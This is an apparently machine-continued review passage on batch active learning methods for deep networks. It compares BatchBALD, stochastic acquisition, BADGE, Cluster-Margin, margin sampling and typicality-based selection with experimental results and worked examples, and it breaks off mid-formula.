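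*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Diethe and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy problem in which BatchBALD picks the same point twice. The paper's alternative measures how the images' predicted probabilities vary together across draws of the weights and scores a batch by the determinants of the resulting covariance matrices. Two identical images make a determinant zero, which rules the pair out. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 10 and 50, this method was faster and more accurate than BatchBALD.

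### Copying every digit

For their main test, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal added two copies of every image to the MNIST training set and applied slight random noise so that no two images were identical. They started a small convolutional network with 20 labelled digits, two from each class, and had each rule choose ten images at a time. They retrained the network from scratch after each batch and reported the median of six runs.

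BALD did worse than random sampling, while BatchBALD did much better than BALD. Least confidence, computed with Monte Carlo dropout, did about as well as random sampling. The copies hardly affect random sampling, because a hundred images drawn at random from 180,000 have only about a one in twenty chance of including two copies of the same original image.

They then varied the number of copies and recorded how many labels each rule needed to reach 90% accuracy:

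| Extra copies of each image | BALD | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 |

This is much stronger evidence than Sener and Savarese's plot of clustered queries, because only the amount of redundancy changes from row to row. If BALD had queried every copy of each image it chose, it would have needed about five times as many labels with four extra copies as with none, but it needed only two and a half times as many. The noise in the images, and in scores estimated from only ten dropout passes, probably kept some copies from being queried together.

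### Batch size without the copies

On ordinary MNIST, BALD did best when it queried one image at a time, and its performance dropped substantially as the batch size rose to 40. BatchBALD did equally well with batches of 5 and 10, and only slightly worse with 40. With batches of 10, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy after a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for BALD, and performed nearly as well as BALD did when querying one image at a time.

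Querying one image at a time worked best, and using the same score to fill batches hurt performance. This is the opposite of what the phrase "single-query methods fail on deep networks" suggests. Querying one image at a time was feasible here because the network was small and needed only a few hundred labels.

EMNIST is harder, with 47 classes of letters and digits. BALD did not beat random sampling on it, even with batches of five and no deliberate copies, while BatchBALD beat both. BALD also chose few examples of some classes, while BatchBALD chose more evenly across classes. A batch may therefore be redundant even without near-copies, since a network can learn much the same thing from many different drawings of the same confusing letters.

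The EMNIST comparison isolates the effect of batches less well than the copying experiment. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal did not report BALD with single queries on EMNIST, so some of BALD's failure there may be unrelated to batches. They also disabled the same units for every image when computing BatchBALD, which the joint score requires, but let the disabled units vary for BALD because the extra noise usually helped it.

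The gain was smaller on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with downscaled ImageNet images. Using a pretrained VGG-16 and batches of ten, BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 that BALD needed.

### Why large batches are expensive

An exact joint score must account for every combination of labels the batch could receive, and b images with K classes have Kᵇ combinations. With ten classes, five images have 100,000 possible combinations and ten images have ten billion. With EMNIST's 47 classes, five images have about 229 million. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal therefore computed the score exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch, then switched to 10,000 sampled combinations.

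Sampling stops the running time from growing exponentially, but BatchBALD is still slow. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) reports timings on a pool of 10,000 images with ten classes. BatchBALD took over nine minutes to choose 10 images and more than eight hours to choose 500. Choosing the images with the top BALD scores took 0.2 seconds in both cases.

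The estimate also gets worse as the batch grows. With k dropout passes, the labels can at most identify which of k sets of weights is the right one, so the estimated joint score cannot exceed the logarithm of k. That is 2.3 nats for ten passes and 4.6 for a hundred. If each image supplies 0.6 nats, four unrelated images reach the limit for ten passes, after which every remaining candidate appears to add almost nothing. Twenty such images would supply 12 nats, which would take more than 160,000 passes to represent.

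Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, avoid the joint score. Their method draws a plausible label from the model for each image it has already picked, updates the model as if that label were real, and then chooses the next image. It repeats this with ten sets of sampled labels and averages the results. It scores images with EPIG, which measures how much a label would reveal about the labels of other examples rather than about the model's weights.

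In a direct comparison, batches of 20 chosen this way mostly matched 200 single queries and beat batches of the 20 top-scoring examples. BatchBALD did not finish choosing one batch of 20 in the time Hu and Mussmann's method took to complete all ten rounds. However, Hu and Mussmann used logistic regression on features from pretrained networks. Updating such a model takes little computation, whereas retraining a deep network after every imagined label would bring back the computation that batches are meant to avoid.

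### Adding noise to the scores

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues describe the problem with top scorers differently, noting that filling a batch from one ranking assumes the ranking would stay the same as labels came in. They tested this assumption on MNIST by starting a network with 20 labels, querying one image at a time with BALD, and comparing later rankings with the first. After about 50 queries, the new ranking of the images that had originally scored in the top 1% was negatively correlated with the original one. Randomness in training could remove the agreement between two rankings but would not normally reverse it, so the reversal probably happened because the network had learned from similar images.

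They also froze the ranking and kept taking images from it. Starting from 20 labels, the frozen ranking matched single queries for about 20 more labels and then did worse. Starting from 120 labels, when the network was already 93% accurate, it matched them for about 50 more. These are single runs on an easy dataset, but they suggest using small batches early and larger ones later.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the scores before taking the top b. In the version they recommend for BALD and entropy, this amounts to drawing images one after another, without replacement, with

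probability of drawing an image ∝ (its score)^β.

Setting β to zero gives random sampling, and a very large β selects the top-scoring images. With β = 1 in the earlier example, the chance of drawing both A and its copy falls from 100% to 53%. The method does not measure whether two images are alike. It relies on a large pool containing many other images with fairly high scores, which make a batch less likely to include both copies.

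The extra computing time is negligible. On MNIST with every digit repeated four times, all the randomised versions of BALD clearly beat plain BALD. The version above nearly matched BatchBALD with β = 1 and beat it with β tuned to 8. MIO-TCD is a collection of traffic-camera images that includes real duplicates. On this dataset, with batches of 100, randomised BALD did slightly better than plain BALD and much better than random sampling. Plain BALD also beat random sampling there, so duplicates in the pool do not always do as much damage as they did on repeated MNIST.

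The 2021 paper concluded that there was no reason to keep selecting the top-scoring points. In the published version, *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2023), Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues instead ask when computationally demanding batch methods are "pulling their weight". Hu and Mussmann's results don't support always rejecting top-scoring points or always adding the same amount of noise. They counted how often each method was statistically tied with the best Bayesian method across 11 datasets and several label budgets. Adding noise with β = 1 raised BALD's rate from 33% to 51% but lowered EPIG's from 68% to 43%. The right amount of noise seems to depend on the score and the dataset, and tuning it would use up labels that active learning is supposed to save.

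Lu, Li and Lin apply a similar idea to ordinary uncertainty sampling in *A More Robust Baseline for Active Learning by Injecting Randomness*. They report that adding 10% randomness improves uncertainty sampling where it loses to random sampling and keeps its advantage where it wins. A later section covers others' proposals to mix random and uncertain queries as a defence against poisoning.

### What single queries would not fix

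Querying one image at a time removes overlap but would still waste labels on images whose class nobody could predict, like those in Li and Rudzicz's noisy region. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues used a set of synthetic characters, some hidden behind random shapes. The entropy rule favours the hidden characters because the network's predictions for them are uncertain. BALD can avoid them because different draws of the weights should give similarly uncertain predictions.

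Adding noise to the entropy scores largely fixed this problem too. An improvement from added randomness is therefore weak evidence that overlap caused the problem, because random choices dilute any systematic mistake in the ranking. Lu and colleagues explain their own results this way, saying that randomness reduces the bias of uncertainty sampling but slightly increases variance.

The score can matter even when the batch size is the same. In Gal and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a rule based on the average standard deviation of the class probabilities needed 695 labels to reach 5% error, about twice as many as BALD. On images of skin lesions, least confidence gave every image in the pool the same score, so smaller batches would not have improved its selections. BALD beat random sampling on those images with batches of 100.

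Even when it queries one image at a time, BALD scores images by how much information they give about the model's weights, whether or not that information improves accuracy on the images that matter. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal warn that both BALD and BatchBALD work poorly when some classes are much more common than others in the test set, because both select images that help the model learn about every class.

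## Batches chosen by loss gradients

BatchBALD needs several dropout passes per image and becomes very slow as batches grow. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced BADGE (Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings), which needs only one pass through an ordinary network. BADGE turns each unlabelled image into a vector that is long when the model is unsure and whose direction depends on the image's features. It then picks a batch of images whose vectors are long and point in different directions.

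### The gradient embedding

Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. An example with a large gradient causes a large update, so it is a natural choice for labeling. But the gradient depends on the label, which is not yet known. BADGE therefore uses the model's predicted class as the label and computes the gradient only for the last layer's weights.

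Write z for the features, the list of numbers that reaches the last layer, and W_i for the weights that turn them into a score for class i. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_i, and the cross-entropy loss for a label y is

−log p_y = log(Σ_j exp(W_j · z)) − W_y · z.

Now differentiate with respect to W_i. The first term gives p_i z. The second gives −z if i is the label and zero otherwise. With the predicted class as the label, the part of the gradient that belongs to class i is

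g_i = (p_i − 1) z if i is the predicted class, and p_i z if it is not.

The embedding is all K of these parts placed end to end. Its squared length is

(Σ_i p_i² + 1 − 2p_y) × |z|²,

where y is again the predicted class. Any other label would have a lower p_y and so give a longer gradient. The embedding's length is therefore a lower bound on the last-layer gradient that the true label will produce.

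Take a network with two features and two classes. Its score for class 1 is the first feature times log 3 (about 1.1), and its score for class 2 is always zero. It predicts class 1 for all three of these images:

| Image | Features | Probabilities | Embedding | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.32 |
| B | (1, 2) | (0.75, 0.25) | (−0.25, −0.5, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.79 |
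| C | (1, −2) | (0.75, 0.25) | (−0.25, 0.5, 0.25, −0.5) | 0.79 |

The three feature vectors are equally long, so the embeddings differ in length only because of the probabilities. B's embedding is two and a half times as long as A's because the model's prediction for B is less certain. The predictions for B and C are equally uncertain, but B and C have different features, so their embeddings point in different directions.

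An embedding's length depends on the model's uncertainty, but it also scales with |z|. With two classes, an image that the model classifies with 80% confidence has as long an embedding as one it classifies with 60% confidence if the first image's features are twice as long.

### From embeddings to a batch

BADGE chooses the batch with k-means++ seeding, a procedure for picking the starting points of a clustering algorithm:

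1. Pick the first image uniformly at random.
2. For every other image, find the distance D from its embedding to the nearest one already picked.
3. Draw the next image with probability proportional to D².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

Greedy core-set selection always takes the farthest example, whereas this procedure only makes distant examples more likely.

If the pool also contains an exact copy of B and BADGE picks B first, the squared distance to B is 0 for the copy, 0.325 for A and 2 for C. BADGE then draws C with probability 86% and A with probability 14%, and it cannot draw the copy.

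Confident examples are rarely picked, for a similar reason. Their embeddings are all near zero, and therefore near one another, whatever the images show. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 images have embeddings no longer than 0.01 and the other 1,000 have embeddings about 1 long. Once the batch contains one confident image, the squared distances of the remaining confident ones add up to at most 3.6, against roughly 1,000 for the uncertain ones, so the chance that the next pick is another confident image is below 0.4%.

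BADGE measures distances only within the new batch, not to images labelled in earlier rounds. It relies on retraining to make the network confident about images similar to those already labelled, which shortens their embeddings. Retraining will not do this for images whose class nobody could predict, so BADGE can keep selecting them for labelling, much as uncertainty sampling does.

A batch can also include near-copies that fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Suppose slight noise changes the model's prediction for one copy from 51% for class 1 to 51% for class 2. The predicted class changes, so every number in the embedding changes sign, and k-means++ treats the two copies as very different images.

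Another sampler, the k-DPP (determinantal point process), does not have this weakness. It draws a whole batch with probability proportional to the determinant of the matrix of the embeddings' inner products. This determinant is zero if the batch contains duplicate embeddings, and it does not change when one embedding flips its sign. Ash and colleagues found that the two samplers gave almost the same accuracy, so the weakness probably did little harm on their datasets, to which they had added no copies. The k-DPP was much slower with batches of 1,000 and ran out of memory at 10,000.

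Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues tested BADGE on a version of MNIST with every image repeated four times. It did worse than BALD with random noise added to the scores. The comparison was slightly uneven, because BADGE chose 20 images at a time and the noisy version of BALD chose 10.

### Thirty-three settings

BADGE has no settings to tune, so Ash and colleagues could test the same version across many conditions. They used two convolutional networks (an 18-layer ResNet and an 11-layer VGG) and a two-layer perceptron, which has no convolutions. They trained all three on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and only the perceptron on MNIST and four non-image datasets from OpenML, a public repository.

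That makes 11 pairs of dataset and network. Each run began with labels for 100 randomly chosen examples and added batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The three batch sizes give 33 settings, each repeated five times. The comparison methods were random sampling, the three uncertainty scores, greedy core-set selection and ALBL (Active Learning by Learning), which chooses between core-set selection and least confidence in each round.

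They compared every pair of rules at several label budgets, leaving out budgets so large that all the rules had reached similar accuracy. One rule beat another at a given budget if a paired t-test on the five runs was significant at the 5% level, which required

t = √5 × (mean difference in error) ÷ (standard deviation of the differences)

to exceed 2.776. This rewards consistency more than size. Differences of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points give t = 14, while differences of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 points have the same mean but give t = 1.4.

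BADGE had the best record across all 33 settings. Margin sampling did about as well as BADGE with batches of 100 or 1,000 but did worse with batches of 10,000, where BADGE, core-set selection and ALBL performed best.

This is better evidence about batch size than Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz had, because the same datasets and networks appear at every size. It fits the idea that overlap grows with the batch. However, the learner also retrains less often with larger batches, so its scores are more out of date by the end of each batch.

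Core-set selection did well only with the convolutional networks or the largest batches. With the perceptron, it often did worse than random sampling on the harder datasets. Ash and colleagues suggest that the perceptron's features mean little on such data, so distances between them do not reliably show which images differ.

They also checked for overlap directly, using the same determinant as the k-DPP, which is zero when some of a batch's embeddings are linear combinations of the others. Least confidence chose the longest embeddings of any rule, but some of its batches had a determinant of zero on one OpenML dataset and in the first rounds on SVHN. Runs with many such batches seemed to have poor accuracy. This is a correlation judged from plots, so it is weaker evidence for the overlap explanation than the experiment in which Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal copied every digit.

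### Diversity early, uncertainty late

Ash and colleagues often saw diversity-based selection work better in early rounds and uncertainty-based selection work better in later ones. In one of their examples, core-set selection beats the confidence-based rules at first and then falls behind them. BADGE matches whichever is ahead.

A likely explanation is that the two kinds of rule find different mistakes. Early on, whole regions of the data have no labels. Uncertainty rules miss any of these regions where the network is confidently wrong, while core-set selection picks some images there because they are far from anything labelled. After thousands of labels, few unlabelled regions remain, so labelling another distant image mostly confirms what the network already predicts. The remaining mistakes lie near the boundaries between classes, where uncertainty rules select images.

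BADGE can shift from favouring varied images to favouring uncertain ones without a setting to control the change. While the network is unsure about most of the pool, most embeddings are long, and the choice depends mainly on their direction. As the network becomes confident, most embeddings shrink towards zero, and the images it is still unsure about stand out by their longer embeddings.

Core-set selection does not take an early lead in every experiment. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in batches of 100. With 3,500 labels, core-set selection reached 54.7% accuracy, margin sampling 54.9% and random sampling 54.5%. With 11,000 labels, the figures were 65.0%, 66.0% and 63.8%. Margin sampling was already slightly ahead of core-set selection at 3,500 labels, and its lead grew with more labels.

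Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) note in *Uncertainty Herding* that rules suited to many labels can be far worse than random sampling when labels are few, and that rules suited to few labels do poorly as labels accumulate. They also note that the dividing line varies from problem to problem, and no one knows in advance where it will fall.

### Cluster-Margin

BADGE compares the pool with every new pick, which becomes slow when a batch contains hundreds of thousands of examples. Cluster-Margin, from *Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021), does most of that work at the start of the run.

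It first trains the network on a random labelled set and computes the features of every image in the pool. It then groups the images by hierarchical clustering. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, until even the closest pair is farther apart than a chosen threshold. This happens only once. Each round then has three steps:

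1. Take the unlabelled images with the smallest margins, more of them than the batch can hold.
2. Sort these images into their clusters, and put the clusters in order from smallest to largest.
3. Go through the clusters in that order, taking one random image from each, and start again from the smallest cluster that still has images left, until the batch is full.

Suppose 12 images pass the margin filter, they fall into clusters of one, two and nine, and the batch holds six. The first pass takes one image from each cluster. The second takes one each from the clusters of two and nine, and the last place goes to the cluster of nine. The batch then holds one, two and three images from the three clusters. Plain margin sampling might have taken all six from the cluster of nine.

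Selection starts with the smallest clusters because they tend to lie in sparse parts of the data. If there are more clusters than places in the batch, the largest clusters contribute no images. An isolated image with a small margin therefore has a good chance of being selected, which an attacker could try to exploit.

Citovsky and colleagues tested the method on Open Images, which has nine million training images and almost 20,000 classes. Each label is a yes-or-no answer about one image and one class, such as whether a picture contains a dog. They started with a pretrained 101-layer ResNet and 300,000 random labels, then added ten batches of either 100,000 or a million labels. They measured average precision, which is high when the model ranks true image–class pairs above false ones, and averaged the results over three runs.

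Cluster-Margin did best at both batch sizes. The table gives the share of a rival's labels that it needed to match the rival's best result:

| Batch size | Margin | BADGE | Core-set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 71% | 66% | 53% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 38% | 40% | 35% |

With the smaller batches, margin sampling was the best competing method, and Cluster-Margin matched its final result with 29% fewer labels (about 920,000 instead of 1.3 million). With batches of a million, Cluster-Margin needed 60% fewer labels than the best competing method.

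Plain margin sampling, a rule designed for single queries, beat random sampling even when it selected batches of a million examples. It also beat BADGE and core-set selection, except in the last rounds with the largest batches. So an uncertainty rule can waste labels on overlapping examples and still do no worse than random sampling.

Random selection of pairs, as well as clustering, may contribute to the gap between Cluster-Margin and margin sampling. Margin sampling scored each image–class pair and took those with the lowest margins. Cluster-Margin chose images first, then drew pairs at random from the classes with labels available for those images. This randomness can help an uncertainty rule even without clustering. But core-set selection drew its pairs in the same way and still did poorly, so random pairs are not enough to explain the result.

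Citovsky and colleagues also ran a smaller test with batches of 5,000, using a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. Averaged over ten runs, Cluster-Margin did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tied with margin sampling on SVHN, where both beat the other methods. BADGE came close to margin sampling on both CIFAR datasets and trailed it on SVHN.

Core-set selection did no better than random sampling on any of the three datasets, the opposite of what Sener and Savarese reported on the same datasets with nearly the same network. Citovsky and colleagues suspect this is because they used the greedy version. That explanation is not very convincing, because the greedy version alone beat the rival methods in Sener and Savarese's own test on CIFAR-100. Starting from ImageNet weights is another difference that could matter, since it changes the features that core-set selection uses to measure distance.

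Some theory also supports spreading out the uncertain queries. Suppose the remaining uncertainty is about where a threshold lies on a line. The widest gap between neighbouring labels is about 1/k if k labels are evenly spaced and about (log k)/k if they are random, which is roughly seven times as wide for a thousand labels. Citovsky and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the k points beats random choice by more than a factor of about log k. For one simple family of classifiers in d dimensions, they guarantee an improvement of (log k)/d. Even with a million labels, log k is only about 14, so there is no guaranteed improvement for the 128 features in the Open Images test unless the data effectively occupy far fewer dimensions.

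### What the two methods cost to run

For a pool of n examples and a batch of k, BADGE needs about n × k distance calculations in every round. With nine million images and a batch of 100,000, that is 900 billion. Cluster-Margin needs about n² log n steps to cluster the pool once, then about n log n steps per round, roughly the work of sorting the pool. Citovsky and colleagues found they could reduce the clustering work by clustering only the starting set and assigning every other image to one of those clusters, with no visible loss in performance.

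To finish each round on Open Images in under ten hours, the researchers had to split the pool at random into 20 parts for BADGE with the smaller batches and 200 with the larger ones. BADGE then chose a share of the batch from each part separately. Splitting the pool into m parts divides the number of distance calculations by m, but BADGE then doesn't compare images across parts, so it can pick similar ones. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, ten parts gave about the same accuracy as one. The researchers did not make that comparison with 200 parts, so BADGE may have been at a disadvantage in the largest test.

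BADGE can take a long time even on small pools. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues timed BADGE and BatchBALD on the same pool of 10,000 images. BADGE was much faster, but still took 9 seconds to choose 10 images, 82 seconds to choose 100 and almost seven minutes to choose 500. At that rate, choosing 5,000 would take more than an hour.

The length of BADGE's embeddings is also a problem, because each one has a block of features for every class. In the CIFAR-100 test, with 100 classes and 4,096 features, each embedding has 409,600 numbers, and storing them for 40,000 images would take about 65 gigabytes. But a program does not need to store the full embeddings. Each is the product of a short list of class factors and the feature vector, so the program can calculate the distance between any two embeddings from these lists, which hold 4,196 numbers per image.

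That shortcut saves memory but does not make the distances more informative. *Towards Multimodal Active Learning* (2025) covers matching images with texts, where almost every item is effectively its own class. A version of BADGE adapted to this task did worse than the paper's own method. The paper hypothesizes that such extremely long embeddings make the clustering step ineffective.

### How BADGE's lead has held up

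Recent comparisons still place BADGE near the top, but usually by a small distance. Bui and colleagues used it as a rival to their own rule, which first queries the images on which it estimates the model's stated confidence to be least accurate. They averaged ten runs, with batches of 10 for the two MNIST datasets, 50 for SVHN and 100 for CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. These are the accuracies at the end of the runs:

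| Dataset | Random | Core-set | Best uncertainty rule | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.2% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| SVHN | 87.6% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.9% | 78.8% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 65.0% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

BADGE beats random sampling by two to three points on each dataset, but the best uncertainty rule scores within a point of BADGE on all four and higher on Fashion-MNIST. The uncertainty column slightly overstates how well those rules perform, because it reports the best rule for each dataset, chosen after the results were known, and that rule is not always the same. Overlap should do little harm in batches this small, so BADGE's main advantage has little chance to matter in this test. But on ImageNet, Bui and colleagues used batches of 10,000 and margin sampling still scored slightly higher than random sampling, at 60.7% against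 60.1%.

BADGE had a smaller lead over random sampling in two other tests. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (Gupta and Lopez, 2026) compares BADGE and seven other rules on CIFAR-10 with batches of 500. Random sampling reached 69.4% and the best rule, Yehuda and colleagues' fixed-radius coverage method, reached 71.2%, so BADGE was at most 1.8 points better than random sampling. Most of the rules were within one standard error of random sampling. Core-set selection came last with 58.7% but was among the strongest rules on three regression datasets in the same paper.

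In Hu and Mussmann's tests on pretrained features, BADGE was statistically tied with the best non-Bayesian method in 39% of comparisons, and random sampling was in 36%. Because the features are fixed in this setting, a query rule cannot help the network learn better ones, which may leave less for BADGE to gain.

Margin sampling has proved more competitive than the early experiments suggested. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) compared it with newer methods on tabular datasets and advised practitioners to keep using it for such data. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) found that only margin-based rules beat random sampling overall, though on most datasets the rules differed by less than 1%.

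## Small label budgets, in logistic regression and image classifiers

Uncertainty sampling can do worse than random sampling even without a deep network or a large batch. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, tested margin sampling with logistic regression, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Margin sampling often did worse than random sampling when there were far fewer labels than features. They queried one example at a time and retrained after every label, so overlap within a batch cannot be the cause.

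### Why labels near the boundary can mislead

With two classes, all three uncertainty scores pick the example nearest the current decision boundary. Țifrea and colleagues analysed this rule on artificial data in which every example has d features but only one predicts the class. That feature is positive in one class and negative in the other, so the labels contain no noise and a boundary can separate the classes perfectly. The feature's distance from zero follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, cut off at zero. The other d − 1 features are noise.

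The learner starts with labels for a few randomly chosen examples, then queries examples near the boundary of its current classifier or, in an oracle version, near the true boundary, which no real learner would know. To simplify the proof, Țifrea and colleagues let the learner make all these queries at once. In their simulations, this did at least as well as querying one at a time.

They prove that, with high probability, the oracle version has a higher error than random sampling if:

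- there are far more features than labels, and far more examples in the pool than labels;
- the random starting examples make up only a small share of the labels;
- μ/σ is below 2, so that many examples in the pool lie near the true boundary.

A similar theorem covers the ordinary version. It also requires σ to be greater than 1 and the typical example to lie far enough from the boundary for the starting classifier to do better than chance.

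When there are more features than labels, many boundaries fit all the labels perfectly. Unregularised logistic regression ends up with the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. In high dimensions, the noise parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular, so this widest-gap classifier is close to the sum of the labelled examples, with those from the negative class multiplied by −1.

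In that sum, the useful feature always adds up in the same direction. If n labelled examples lie at an average distance m from the true boundary, it contributes nm. The noise parts point in random directions and partly cancel, which leaves a length of about √(nd). The classifier therefore weights noise against signal in the ratio

√(nd) ÷ nm = √(d/n) ÷ m.

Margin sampling has the same d and n as random sampling but a smaller m, because it picks examples near the boundary. With 1,000 features (d), 100 labels (n) and examples that typically lie 2 units from the boundary (m), random sampling gives a ratio of about 1.6, and the classifier gets about 10% of new examples at that distance wrong. If only ten of the labels are random and the other 90 belong to examples 0.1 units from the boundary, the average distance falls to 0.29, the ratio rises to 10.9, and the error on the same new examples rises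 to about 43%.

In two dimensions, the same 90 labels would determine the boundary almost exactly, because a tilted line would misclassify some of the labeled points. With 1,000 features, a badly tilted boundary can still classify all 90 correctly by fitting their noise.

With few labels, an oracle version of uncertainty sampling that knows exactly where the decision boundary is does worse than the ordinary version, both in theory and on real data. So the poor performance here is not due to a "cold start", the common explanation that a model trained on so little data cannot judge its own uncertainty.

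### Fifteen real datasets

Țifrea and colleagues then tested 15 two-class datasets from fields such as finance, ecology, chemistry and histology. Ten have between 100 and 308 features. The others are christine (1,636 features), epsilon (2,000), guillermo and riccardo (4,296 each) and real-sim (20,958). They balanced the two classes and removed training examples that a linear classifier could not fit, which should have helped margin sampling. Each run started with six labels and stopped when the number of labels reached a quarter of the number of features, or 3,000 for real-sim. The ten datasets with the fewest features therefore had maximum budgets of only 25 to 77 labels.

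On most datasets, random sampling was more likely than not to give a lower error than margin sampling over a broad range of budgets. Margin sampling generally overtook it as the number of labels grew, but on the riccardo dataset it had still not done so after more than a thousand labels.

They drew 100 random starting sets and compared margin sampling's largest losses with its largest gains, using the 95th percentile of each. The median loss was bigger than the median gain on 9 of the 15 datasets. The earlier workshop version, *Uniform versus uncertainty sampling* (2022), plots both on an axis that ends at about 15 percentage points of test error. The comparison is somewhat biased against margin sampling because it leaves out the larger budgets at which margin sampling had done better.

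Balancing the classes also affected the results. When Țifrea and colleagues kept the original class ratios, which were up to 15 to 1, margin sampling beat random sampling over a broad range of budgets. Querying near the boundary probably finds more examples of the rare class, as Lewis and Gale intended when they used it on news stories. The warning about small budgets therefore applies mainly to balanced problems.

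Another experiment supports the geometric explanation. Țifrea and colleagues fitted a boundary to the fully labelled data and removed the quarter or half of the examples closest to it. Margin sampling then improved a great deal, even on riccardo. This method is impractical because it requires all the labels. They also tried a feasible version, avoiding the examples closest to the current model's boundary, but it did not help because many of the truly difficult examples stayed in the pool.

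Other remedies only partly worked. When some of the margin queries were replaced with random ones, random sampling still did better at many budgets. Core-set selection often beat margin sampling, but it could still do worse than random sampling on some datasets, including a9a and philippine. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, closed the gap mostly by making both classifiers inaccurate.

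Țifrea and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on five image datasets, with at most 1,100 labels and batches of 20. Least-confidence sampling did poorly on several of the datasets. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of linear classifiers explains this.

### Choosing typical images

In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) ran an oracle test on CIFAR-10. They trained one network on the whole labelled dataset and used its margins to choose images for another network, ten at a time. Choosing the images with the smallest margins did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling, although the same margins worked well with large budgets. So in image classification, too, better estimates of uncertainty do not fix uncertainty sampling when labels are scarce.

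They propose doing the opposite and labelling the most typical images first. Their method, TypiClust, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the pool without labels, using a self-supervised method such as SimCLR, and use it to turn each image into a list of features.
2. Group the images into as many clusters as there will be labels after this round, counting the existing ones. At least as many clusters as there are new queries will then contain no labelled image.
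3. Take the largest clusters without a label, and query the most typical image in each.

An image is typical if it has close neighbours:

typicality = 1 ÷ (average distance to the 20 nearest neighbours).

If those neighbours are 0.5 away on average, the typicality is 2; if they are 4 away, as for an isolated image, it is 0.25. The clusters are needed because the most typical images in a dataset tend to be nearly identical. Hacohen and colleagues found that the method did much worse if they left out the clusters or took a random image from each.

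ProbCover is the fixed-radius coverage method of Yehuda and colleagues. It uses similar features but no clusters in its selection step. With a radius δ, it works like this:

1. For each image, list the images within δ of it.
2. Cross off every image that already has a label within δ.
3. Query the image with the most images left on its list, then cross those off everywhere.
4. Repeat step 3 until the batch is full.

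On the earlier line, 0 is labelled and 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 are in the pool. With a radius of 1, the label at 0 already covers 1. Labelling 5 or 6 would cover two new points, while labelling any other point would cover only one. ProbCover therefore picks 5 or 6, whereas core-set selection picks the isolated point at 10.

The radius δ should be as large as possible without mixing classes. Since the classes are unknown, Yehuda and colleagues group the images into as many clusters as there are classes and use the clusters instead. They choose the largest δ at which at least 95% of the images have only members of their own cluster within that distance.

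They justify this with a bound for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled image:

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

Coverage is the share of images within distance δ of a labeled image, and purity is the share of images whose neighbors within δ all belong to the same class as they do. Any uncovered image may be misclassified, but a covered image can be misclassified only if its nearest labeled image belongs to another class, which makes it impure. With 60% coverage and 95% purity, the error is therefore at most 40% + 5% = 45%.

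Core-set selection amounts to requiring 100% coverage and minimizing the radius. This is reasonable with thousands of labels, but with only ten, covering every point takes a radius so large that it includes points from different classes, and the bound becomes useless.

### Results with a few labels per class

Hacohen and colleagues tested TypiClust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, adding between one and ten labels per class in each round. When they trained networks only on the labelled images, TypiClust clearly beat random sampling. The uncertainty rules, core-set selection and BADGE did no better than random sampling, and sometimes did worse. TypiClust can choose its first batch before any labels exist, while the other rules had to start from random images. It still did better when it also started from random images.

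The gains were largest with FlexMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. With ten labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen by TypiClust, FlexMatch reached 93.2% accuracy, which Hacohen and colleagues describe as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. The result is an average of only three runs. With so few labels, a random set will often miss some classes, and TypiClust's sets were better balanced. Balance doesn't fully explain the gain, though, because TypiClust also beat random sets with equal numbers from every class.

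Yehuda and colleagues found that ProbCover did even better with about one label per class per round, using the same features as TypiClust. Its advantage shrank sharply when they measured distances using raw pixels instead of those features.

ProbCover was also better than core-set selection at choosing the first 100 CIFAR-10 images. In the two larger tests described earlier, ProbCover significantly beat random sampling when choosing 1,000 images but was the least effective method when choosing 5,000. Core-set selection beat random sampling only with the larger budget.

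### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

Hacohen and colleagues explain this reversal with a simple model. A share p of the data is easy to learn and the rest is hard, and each label in the hard part is worth only a fraction α of a label in the easy part. In their example, the error after m₁ easy and m₂ hard labels is

p × e^(−m₁) + (1 − p) × e^(−αm₂),

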